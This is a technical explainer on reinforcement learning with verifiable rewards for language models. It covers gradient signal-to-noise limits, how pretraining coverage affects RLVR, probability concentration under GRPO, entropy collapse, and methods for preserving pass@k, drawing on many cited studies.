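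### A limit on the signal-to-noise ratio

Song and colleagues derive a more general limit, which concerns the gradient rather than the group. Choose any direction in which the model's parameters could move, and let g be the rate at which a response's log-probability changes in that direction. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, each rollout gives an estimate Z = r × g, where r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The signal is the size of the average of Z, and the noise is its root mean square. Incorrect responses contribute zero to both, so

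average of Z = p × (average of g among correct responses)

average of Z² = p × (average of g² among correct responses)

Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives

signal-to-noise ratio = √p × |average of g| / √(average of g²) ≤ √p

where both averages are over correct responses. The last step holds because the size of an average never exceeds the root mean square. In other words, as correct responses become rarer, the signal shrinks in proportion to p but the noise only in proportion to √p.

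Averaging N independent rollouts leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise by √N. Raising the signal-to-noise ratio to 1 therefore takes at least 1/p rollouts, which is 10 at p = 0.1 and 10,000 at p = 0.0001. Getting even the sign of the gradient right with 95% confidence takes on the order of 3/p rollouts. The same number gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, as expected, because the estimate is zero without a success.

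A high pass rate doesn't guarantee a good signal. In this bound, p is the average over all training problems, so a model that always solves a tenth of them and never solves the rest has p = 0.1, yet GRPO would get no mixed groups from it. The bound is for REINFORCE without the mean subtraction that GRPO uses. For a closely related method that does subtract a mean, Zhang, Mei and colleagues give a limit that works out to 2√(N p(1 − p)) for a group of N rollouts, provided p is below 1/4 or above 3/4. That result comes from the preprint with the notice, but it agrees with Song and colleagues on how the signal fades as p approaches zero. It also reflects the loss of signal when the model succeeds nearly every time, which the √p limit does not.

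The calculation by Song and colleagues assumes that rollouts still come from the starting model, so it describes the beginning of training. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on harder ones, the number of rollouts needed falls as training goes on. In one of their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned, initially solved 0.1% of a set of binary-matrix puzzles. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 12.5%, although training with critiques from a larger model reached about 98%. The model may have solved some puzzles much more often than the 0.1% average, and those may have provided the early rewards that GRPO needed.

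### What pretraining does to variance

Pretraining reduces the relative noise in the gradient, but it increases the variance of the reward itself. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a model that nearly always fails and reaches its maximum at p = 0.5.

| Success probability, p | Variance of the reward | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Limit on signal-to-noise ratio, one rollout | Rollouts for a ratio of 1, at least |
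|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 8% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 0.71 | 2 |

Between the first and third rows, the variance of the reward rises 900-fold while the number of rollouts needed falls 1,000-fold. These changes go together because a reward that is always 0 has no variance and carries no information. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) bounds the average squared size of the gradient estimate by a quantity proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. Problems near p = 0.5 are therefore the most informative ones to train on, though this doesn't mean that a finished model should solve half its problems.

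Pretraining also narrows the range of likely outputs, from random strings to mostly readable text, valid equations and programs that run. This narrowing is far more drastic than any that RLVR causes afterwards, but it does not by itself improve the signal-to-noise ratio. A model could write fluent, well-formatted solutions that are always wrong, and its reward signal would still be zero. The narrowing helps RLVR only if the outputs that remain likely include correct responses.

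### Why next-token prediction leaves correct answers within reach

It isn't obvious why training on unlabelled text should give correct responses a useful probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a theoretical explanation. They define a quantity called the coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability that π_data(y) / π_model(y) ≥ N, for responses y drawn from the data

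Despite its name, the coverage profile measures what the model fails to cover, so lower is better. It differs from "coverage" used to mean problems solved. If a response has probability 1% in the data and 0.001% under the model, the ratio is 1,000, so the response counts as missing at N = 100 but not at N = 10,000.

The profile matters for Best-of-N sampling, where a user draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of responses that solve the task is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work with about N samples. The pretraining data must contain such responses. If 10% of the data's responses to a task are correct, and 1% of all its responses to that task are missing from the model at N/10, the error with about N samples is at most about 10%.

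Developers usually track pretraining with cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the next token. This loss is closely tied to the KL divergence between the data and the model, which is the average of the log ratio in the definition above. The coverage profile describes the tail of the same ratio. A standard inequality bounds coverage using KL divergence, but the guarantee is very weak. With a KL divergence of 2 and a target error of 10%, it requires about e²⁰ samples, or roughly half a billion. KL divergence also tends to grow with response length.

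Their main theorem gives a much better guarantee, with no explicit dependence on length, because the training loss is logarithmic. Each training example whose probability under the model is N times too low adds about log N to the loss. A model that misses a large share of the data therefore fits badly, and training selects against it. Training can still miss rare responses. If one type of response makes up 0.1% of the data distribution, there is a 61% chance that it never appears among 500 training examples. The best-fitting model then gives it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model still covers the other 99.9% of the distribution.

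In an experiment on reasoning about graphs, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. A lower pretraining loss therefore doesn't guarantee a better starting point for repeated sampling, and perhaps not for RLVR either. The link to RLVR is uncertain because the proofs concern Best-of-N, and Chen, Huang and colleagues describe the role of coverage in methods such as GRPO as less well understood. The main theorem also assumes that the model can represent the data distribution exactly.

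### Poor coverage makes exploration expensive

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study reinforcement learning directly. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability of a response at the KL-regularised optimum and its probability in the reference model. For one problem with rewards of 1 and 0, the formula for the optimum gives

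coverage coefficient = 1 / (p + (1 − p) e^(−1/β))

which is close to 1/p when β is small. The same 1/p thus appears as in the signal-to-noise calculation.

When coverage is poor, a simple on-policy method needs the model to generate many responses and needs many of them scored, because it learns from whatever responses happen to appear. Algorithms that deliberately look for informative responses can learn from few scored responses, however poor the coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that works by sampling from the model must generate at least about as many responses as the coverage coefficient, or e^(maximum reward/β) if that is smaller. In RLVR, where a program does the scoring, the number of generated responses usually matters more than the number scored.

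Their theorem is therefore about how much computation learning requires, and it doesn't address what a model could learn with unlimited computation. This distinction matters in practice if learning takes 10,000 responses, which a determined developer could generate, but not if it takes 10²⁵. The proofs cover a simplified setting, roughly a language model in which only the last layer learns. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores one token at a time needs good coverage only of individual tokens, a much weaker requirement than good coverage of whole responses.

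### RLVR at successive stages of pretraining

If pretraining supplies the correct responses, RLVR should work badly on a model's earliest pretraining checkpoints and better on later ones. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints. They applied GRPO to each checkpoint with 32 rollouts per question, and compared the results with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Each run continued until its performance levelled off.

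RLVR worked surprisingly early on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, raising first-attempt accuracy from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. From 10 billion tokens on, direct RLVR matched fine-tuning followed by GRPO, even though it used no written solutions for training.

However, the result at 4 billion tokens depends on the random seed. The companion post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), reports the best of four seeds for the early checkpoints. For one unfavourable seed, the training reward looked nearly the same as for a successful one, but first-attempt accuracy on the test barely moved and pass@32 fell. On held-out questions, that run earned only the small reward for correct formatting. The instability disappeared by 10 billion tokens. This fits a noisy gradient at low p, although the experiment didn't measure the signal-to-noise ratio.

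On the harder competition problems in the MATH benchmark, direct RLVR improved accuracy by 5% to 10% but never caught up with the models that had learned from written solutions. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- Pretraining a model with 4 billion parameters on the same data gave a better starting point, but RLVR added no more to it than to the smaller model.
- Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining made the gain from RLVR substantially larger, and direct RLVR then matched supervised fine-tuning.

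Some of the added text was solutions to MATH-style problems, so it provided much the same kind of material as fine-tuning would have.

Using more rollouts per question did not raise final accuracy either. To imitate early and late checkpoints, the researchers sorted questions by how often one model solved them in 64 attempts, into a hard set (at most 8 successes) and an easy set (at least 16). They then trained on each set with either 5 or 64 rollouts per question. Both settings reached similar peak accuracy. Training with 64 rollouts improved the model more per question, but training with 5 took less compute to reach the same accuracy, especially on the hard set.

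The odds of getting a mixed group suggest why. At p = 0.05, a group of 64 has a 96% chance of containing a success, and a group of 5 has a 23% chance. But 64 rollouts would fill nearly 13 groups of 5, and about 3 of those would contain a success on average. So the total number of rollouts matters more than the size of each group, provided there are plenty of questions at that level of difficulty. Results on the hard set are weak evidence about p = 0.0001, where neither group size would help much.

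These results suggest that pretraining affected both how fast RLVR worked and the level it reached. On MATH, training had levelled off below the alternatives, and changing the pretraining data changed that level. However, this limit was shown only for this algorithm, these questions and this amount of training. The results also don't show what happens from random weights, because the earliest successful run started from a model that solved 2% of the test problems.

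Bansal and colleagues also report that direct RLVR expanded the model's distribution, because pass@32 rose along with first-attempt accuracy. When RLVR followed fine-tuning on the same questions, pass@32 fell slightly. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, so RLVR could do little except refine them. These results are good evidence that sharpening depends on the earlier training stages, but weaker evidence that RLVR produces new solutions. If a model solved each problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@32 would be 48%. Raising that rate to 18% would take pass@32 to nearly 100%, even though the model could already solve every problem within a few hundred attempts.

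*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also examines how much prior exposure RLVR needs. Bansal and colleagues cite it as relating the threshold for useful RLVR to the base model's basic skills and the difficulty of the training problems. One would expect such a threshold from the signal-to-noise bound, because p depends on both skills and difficulty. It would also explain why the same 1-billion-parameter model was ready for GSM8K long before it was ready for MATH.

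### RLVR settles on one format from the pretraining data

Pretraining also influences what kind of correct response RLVR makes more common. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures of mathematical text and three sets of solved problems. Each set had a recognisable format, with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 using two different styles of code and OpenMathInstruct2 using ordinary language. They then trained the models on GSM8K questions, mostly with PPO, and tracked which format the responses used.

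A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass over the questions, and its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. The accuracy of majority votes among 64 samples rose by about 5%, but pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, some ordinary-language solutions remained, pass@64 stayed stable, and first-attempt accuracy was about the same. So in this case much of the loss of variety wasn't necessary for the gain. The objective doesn't require that loss either, because the exact optimum under a KL penalty keeps every format that yields correct answers.

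RLVR usually amplified the format that was most accurate at the start. One small model began with 62% of its responses in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and shifted to TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares hardly changed and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, yet the model shifted to OpenMathInstruct1's and its overall accuracy dropped. At 1 billion parameters, a model pretrained on all three sets shifted to ordinary language, which had been its least common format. Initial frequency and accuracy don't fully predict which format RLVR will amplify.

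All of these formats were in the pretraining data, so the experiment can't show whether RLVR would have invented another. It does show how much the pretraining data affected final accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter models on 500 problems from MATH after RLVR on GSM8K. The model whose only solved problems in pretraining came from TinyGSM improved from 4.8% to 9.6%. The model that had also seen OpenMathInstruct2, which includes synthetic problems modelled on MATH, improved from 33.4% to 43.6%. Even after RLVR doubled its accuracy, the first model was still far below the second model's starting point. Both models practised only on grade-school questions during RLVR, so the comparison doesn't show how much harder problems would have improved the first one.

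## Why updates from a few samples concentrate probability

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, RLVR made models drop formats that the exact optimum under a KL penalty would have kept. Much of this difference arises because each training step uses a gradient estimated from a handful of rollouts, and even the exact gradient raises the probability of common correct answers faster than that of rare ones.

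### The expected update favours common answers

Suppose each possible response y to one problem has its own adjustable score, or logit, z(y). A softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(y′))

Raising z(y) by a small amount raises π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers every other π(y′) at the rate π(y)π(y′). Without a KL penalty, training maximises the success probability p = Σ π(y′) r(y′), where r is again the reward of 1 or 0. Adding up the effects of z(y) on p gives

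∂p/∂z(y) = π(y) r(y) − π(y) Σ π(y′) r(y′) = π(y) (r(y) − p)

A step of size 1 raises the logit of each correct response by π(y)(1 − p) and lowers the logit of each incorrect one by π(y)p. The factor π(y) appears because the model learns from a response only as often as it samples it. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general formula for a single token, which reduces to this one when the advantage is r − p. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that the logit changes always sum to zero, so the update redistributes probability.

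For example, if a problem has two correct answers with probabilities 0.30 and 0.05, and one wrong answer with probability 0.65, the total probability of a correct answer is p = 0.35. One step of size 1 changes the three logits by +0.195, +0.0325 and −0.2275. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.39, 0.055 and 0.55. Both correct answers become more likely, but the ratio between their probabilities grows from 6 to about 7. The table shows how the same problem develops, with many small steps after the first row.

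| Stage | Common correct | Rare correct | Wrong | Ratio of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 5% | 65% | 6 |
| 90% success | 86% | 4.1% | 10% | 21 |
| 99% success | 98% | 1.4% | 1% | 68 |

The rare answer's probability peaks at about 5.8%, when the model succeeds 60% of the time, and then declines even though the answer is correct. If the model reached 99% success with the original odds between the correct answers, the rare answer would have a probability of 14%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies all three logit changes by the same number, so it changes the speed of this process but not its path.

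Yao and colleagues predict that prolonged training can reverse the trend. Once a favoured token has a probability near 1, it stops gaining, and a rare token with a higher reward can overtake it. For example, a rare opening that leads to a correct answer 90% of the time could overtake a favoured one that does so 60% of the time. A rare answer can't overtake a favoured one this way if both earn a reward of 1, because the rare one never has the higher advantage.

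The model above uses exact averages, whereas real training uses a few noisy samples. It also gives each response its own logit, whereas a language model uses the same parameters to compute its responses to all problems. The model leaves out clipping as well. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that clipping updates with negative advantages raises entropy, and clipping those with positive advantages lowers it. The clipping limits can therefore slow the concentration or speed it up.

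### Correct answers missing from the group

A correct answer with a probability of 5% is absent from about two thirds of groups of 8 rollouts. If the group contains other correct answers, the update reinforces those instead.

Suppose the common correct answer has reached a probability of 65%, the rare correct answer is at 5% and the wrong answer is at 30%. A typical group might contain the common answer five times, the wrong one three times and the rare one never. If the group's mean reward is subtracted from each reward, a step of size 1 raises the common answer's logit by 0.23, lowers the wrong one's by 0.23 and leaves the rare one's unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 then cuts the rare answer from 5% to 4.5%.

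Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, for the distribution that best fits one group under a KL penalty. Every response missing from the group has its probability multiplied by the same factor, whether it is correct or not. That factor is below 1 when the group contains both correct and incorrect responses and each correct one is more probable than each incorrect one. Correct responses missing from the group therefore start to lose probability once the model has become fairly good at the problem. The loss compounds, because a less probable response appears in fewer later groups.

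They illustrated this with a small classifier that labelled pictures of Persian cats, each represented by four numbers. Both "Cat" and "Persian" earned a reward. In every setting, the classifier ended up using only one of the two labels, and chance early in training decided which. Larger groups delayed this outcome but didn't prevent it. Sampling noise alone can cause it. An exact gradient keeps two equally likely correct answers equally likely, but if one happens to appear more often in an early group, the update makes it more probable and later updates widen the gap. This may also be why nearly all the models that GX-Chen and colleagues trained to output 1 or 2 settled on a single number.

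### How training on one problem can lower success on another

These losses can spread because all problems share the model's parameters. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measure the effect of one problem on another by the inner product of their gradients:

κ(x, x′) = ∇p(x) · ∇p(x′)

A small step that raises success on problem x changes success on another problem x′ by the step size times κ. If κ is negative, progress on x makes the model worse at x′.

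They then compared each problem's gradient with the average gradient, using maths problems and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used 464 easy problems that it solved more than 85% of the time and 86 hard ones that it solved less than 10% of the time. The easy problems' gradients tended to agree with the average, and the hard problems' gradients tended to oppose it. Because κ is symmetric, a step that raises average accuracy would tend to lower success on those hard problems, where repeated sampling matters most. The measurement covered only gradients at the final hidden layer and left out problems of medium difficulty, so it doesn't establish how common such conflicts are in full training.

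In the classifier experiment by Fan and colleagues, training on Persian cats also made the classifier worse at recognising Siamese cats, which were not used in training. The damage was greater when the two breeds had more similar features. Larger groups slowed the collapse on Persian cats but increased the damage to Siamese cats.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports a more direct test in a setting where the model rewards itself without a verifier. Removing the component of the update that all problems shared prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This setting is only loosely comparable to RLVR, because a self-rewarding model can reinforce wrong answers that a verifier would reject.

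### Training on problems the model already solves

As a model improves, more of its training goes to problems it already solves reliably. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* examines this effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained without a KL penalty for 20 passes (epochs) over about 7,500 problems from MATH, with 8 rollouts per problem. Over the run, the share of training devoted to problems with seven or eight correct rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%.

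If the goal is pass@256, nearly all training is overtraining by the study's definition, assuming that a problem's true success rate p is close to the rate seen in its rollouts. If one rollout in eight is correct and p is taken to be 1/8, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. Further training can make the model more reliable on that problem but can't noticeably raise its pass@256. However, one success in eight doesn't show that p is 1/8. A problem with p = 0.2% also produces a success in 1.6% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only about 40%.

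The late epochs brought little benefit. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the same period, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%.

To find out which updates lowered pass@256, the researchers trained separate models on only the problems with zero, one, four or eight successes in the current group. Updates from groups with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updates from groups with more successes tended to lower it, and the declines grew with the number of successes.

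Groups with no successes also come from problems the model can solve. If the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing all eight rollouts. The improvement could therefore come from preserving or strengthening rare solutions as well as from finding new ones. Saturation explains why more training on a solved problem doesn't raise pass@256 on that problem, but it can't explain the measured losses by itself. Those losses were on other problems, so they must have come through the shared parameters.

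The study's remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much a small rise in p should improve pass@k. It estimates this from the number of successes in the group, treating all values of p as equally likely beforehand. With k = 16, problems with zero, one, two and three successes have relative weights of 67, 23, 7 and 2, and problems with four or more contribute nothing. The researchers added this weighting to a recipe that already reduced the weight of correct rollouts to 0.3. The table compares the original recipe, the recipe with gating, and the simpler remedy of stopping the original recipe early. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, in per cent.

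| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Original recipe, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Original recipe, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| With gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Gating matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on every benchmark but lost one or two points of pass@1 on three of them. Its ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three of the 30 problems, and the researchers ran each method only once. Early stopping recovered at least half of the lost pass@256 on the first three benchmarks and required less training.

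### Gains hidden by a falling average

The overtraining study's view that the fall in average pass@256 hides real gains can be tested against its own counts. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the 976 held-out problems. By epoch 20, ordinary RLVR solved 38 of these at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Many of these changes could be due to chance. If a problem's true success probability had stayed the same, a single success would be equally likely to fall in the 256 attempts before training or the 256 after it. Five successes would all fall after training only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 newly solved problems, 3 had at least five successes after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before it.

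These data therefore show few clear gains that could be lost in the average. Even five successes in 256 attempts imply a p of only about 2%, and a problem with 256 failures at the start could still have had a p of 1%. Some gains were also temporary, since 11 of the 265 problems reached five successes at least once across six checkpoints, compared with 3 at the end.

### Learning from failures alone

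GRPO gets no gradient from groups in which every response fails. To get one, the overtraining study used rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the group's mean, so every failure counted as −1. Penalising a sampled response lowers its logit and raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The most probable alternative therefore gains the most, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows, and it may also be wrong.

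Suppose a model gives 60% probability to one wrong answer, 39% to another and 1% to the correct one. If it samples the first wrong answer, a penalty of 1 with a step of size 1 cuts that answer's probability to about 41%. The second wrong answer rises to 58%, while the correct one rises only to 1.02%. Penalties can lead to the correct answer by elimination, but this is slow if there are many plausible mistakes. *ExPO* (2025) concludes that penalties alone don't work well unless the model already gives correct outputs a high probability.

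Penalising wrong responses can work well on a capable base model. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on maths problems with only one kind of feedback at a time. Penalising wrong responses improved pass@k over the base model at every k up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Rewarding correct responses improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k at higher k.

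Both kinds of training have the same expected gradient, because rewarding only correct responses maximises p, and penalising only incorrect ones maximises −(1 − p), which is p minus a constant. The difference in results must therefore come from something the expected gradient leaves out, such as sampling noise or several updates on the same batch. Sampling noise is plausible because, when a model already solves a problem every time, rewards keep reinforcing whichever correct responses it happens to sample, so random imbalances accumulate. Penalties stop at that point because there are no incorrect responses left to penalise. The classifier experiment fits this explanation, since the classifier collapsed faster with raw rewards of 1 and 0 than with the group's mean subtracted from the rewards.

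Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AGPO* that training only on failures can lead to slow gains in single-attempt accuracy and unstable training. Their method keeps a fixed penalty for wrong responses and gives correct ones a reward that shrinks as more responses in the group are correct. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also concludes that training needs both kinds of feedback.

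### Early commitment to the wrong answer

Pass@k inversion is the pattern in which training improves pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* explains it with a model of two modes, or families of responses. The base model produces the correct family with probability w and the wrong family otherwise. Training eventually commits to one of them, and in the idealised version it picks the correct one only if w is above some threshold. The resulting change in pass@k is

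+(1 − w)^k if training commits to the correct family

−[1 − (1 − w)^k] if it commits to the wrong one

When w = 0.01, the right choice raises pass@1 from 1% to 100%, and the wrong one lowers it to 0%. For pass@256, the right choice raises the rate only from 92% to 100%, while the wrong one lowers it to 0%. If training chose correctly on a quarter of such problems, average pass@1 would rise from 1% to 25%, but average pass@256 would fall from 92% to 25%.

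The correct family may become too rare to sample before training has reinforced it, even if the wrong family receives no reward. While a problem's groups contain no successes, updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters, which can make the correct family less likely.

To test this account, the study introduced a safeguard called base anchoring. It draws 8 responses to each training problem from the frozen base model. If at least one is correct, the model trains on that problem with ordinary GRPO. Otherwise, the problem contributes only a KL penalty that holds the model near the base distribution. The test used Qwen2.5-7B, the olympiad-level problem set Omni-MATH, and three random seeds.

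| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

The study attributes the improvement to problems that the base model rarely solves but can solve with repeated sampling. It reports that an average of 654 such problems were lost under GRPO and 91 with anchoring. These counts need checking, because it also reports only 201 losses under GRPO across problems of all kinds. The benchmark scores, which don't depend on these counts, improved for every seed. This supports protecting rare solutions but doesn't show that models commit early, because the study compared only the end results with the theory's predictions and did not track commitment during training.

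Bayesian Boundary Gating gives the most training to problems without observed successes, while base anchoring withholds reward-based training from them. Both methods still kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level, possibly because both act directly on these problems, while GRPO lets the model's behavior on them drift. In a single run of the anchoring experiment, dropping the protected problems raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.5%. Anchoring them instead raised it to 73.2%, so holding the model in place helped more than only removing noisy updates.

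### Falling entropy

Many researchers monitor entropy as an early sign of these problems. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple relation between a model's performance R and its entropy H during training:

R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each training setup. Performance improves as entropy falls, but reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy hits zero. On this view, the model trades entropy for performance and stops improving when it has none left.

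The reason entropy falls follows from the softmax. An expansion in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) shows that, for a small update, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −covariance of log π(y) and Δz(y)

Entropy therefore falls when the most probable responses gain the most probability, and rises when they lose it. In the three-answer example, the first step raises entropy from 0.79 to 0.85 because the most probable answer was wrong. Once the model succeeds 99% of the time, entropy has fallen to 0.13. A model with the same accuracy that kept the original odds between correct answers would have an entropy of 0.46. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much entropy a model loses, so the relation Cui and colleagues found is specific to particular training methods.

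Cui and colleagues also proposed two remedies, described in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Both target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them.

Later tests suggest that total entropy is a poor target. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training but still scored 61% and 71% on MATH-500. Methods that preserved more entropy weren't consistently more accurate. With Clip-Cov, the larger model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its responses reached the length limit and stopped giving answers in the required format. Almost every rollout then failed, leaving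 little signal for recovery.

### Training for pass@k directly

If users can check several attempts, developers can make pass@k itself the training objective. For one problem, the gradient is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p

The update has the same direction as in ordinary training but a different weight. For k = 8, the weight is about 7.5 at p = 0.01 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. In the three-answer example, this objective would still favour the common correct answer over the rare one. It preserves variety mainly because learning slows before the rare answer has lost much of its probability.

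*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) shows how to compute an advantage for this objective from a group of rollouts. A rollout's advantage is the average best reward across all subsets of size k that include it, minus the average best reward across those that don't. In a group of 8 with k = 4, a lone correct rollout has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1/7. If four rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1/35. With five or more correct, every subset of four contains a success, so all advantages are zero and training on that problem pauses.

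Subtracting a suitable baseline also reduces noise in the gradient estimates. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the method reduced gradient variance by 77% compared with an earlier pass@k method that had no such baseline. Average pass@256 over five maths benchmarks was 2.4% higher for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

However, putting more weight on hard problems can lower single-attempt accuracy. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, to improve pass@8. Across five runs, pass@8 on held-out problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. On any single problem, the gradients of the two objectives point the same way. The objectives conflict when hard problems whose gradients oppose the average get most of the weight. The measured gradients fit this explanation, since the average gradients of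 pass@1 and pass@8 were almost perpendicular at the start of training and became increasingly opposed by the end. Some of the fall in pass@1 could have other causes, because the comparison is with the starting model and not with one trained for pass@1.

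## What repeated sampling shows about coverage

If RLVR concentrates probability on answers a model already favours, the trained model should do better with one attempt, but the model it started from should catch up when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing each RLVR-trained model with the same model just before RLVR. They used released models and some they trained themselves.

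| Task | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B | SimpleRL-Zoo models, trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero-7B; DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1; DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench; for Code-R1 also HumanEval+ and MBPP+ |
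| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same model trained on Geometry3K | MathVista, MathVision |

The starting models were purely pretrained for text-only mathematics, but had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation for the other tasks. Each starting model and its trained version received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. In mathematics, each model usually produced 128 responses per problem, or 1,024 on the two small competition sets, AIME and AMC. Pretrained models often ignore the answer format without worked examples, so this setup probably favoured the trained models.

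### Curves that cross

With one attempt, the trained models scored higher. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them in all three kinds of task. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts, or roughly 24 of the 272 problems. On AIME 2024, one trained model led by nearly 30 points at first but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

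Yue and colleagues tracked coverage during training by running GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on 2,000 problems from the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH and held back another 821 for testing. Training used 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, in per cent.

| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
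| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the held-out problems, the first 150 steps gained 15 points of pass@1 for less than one point of pass@256. The next 300 steps gained only 3 points and cost more than 4, which fits the overtraining explanation in the previous section. (The base and 150-step scores on held-out problems match those in the base-anchoring experiment to the decimal, so the later study probably reused them, and the two results shouldn't count as independent.)

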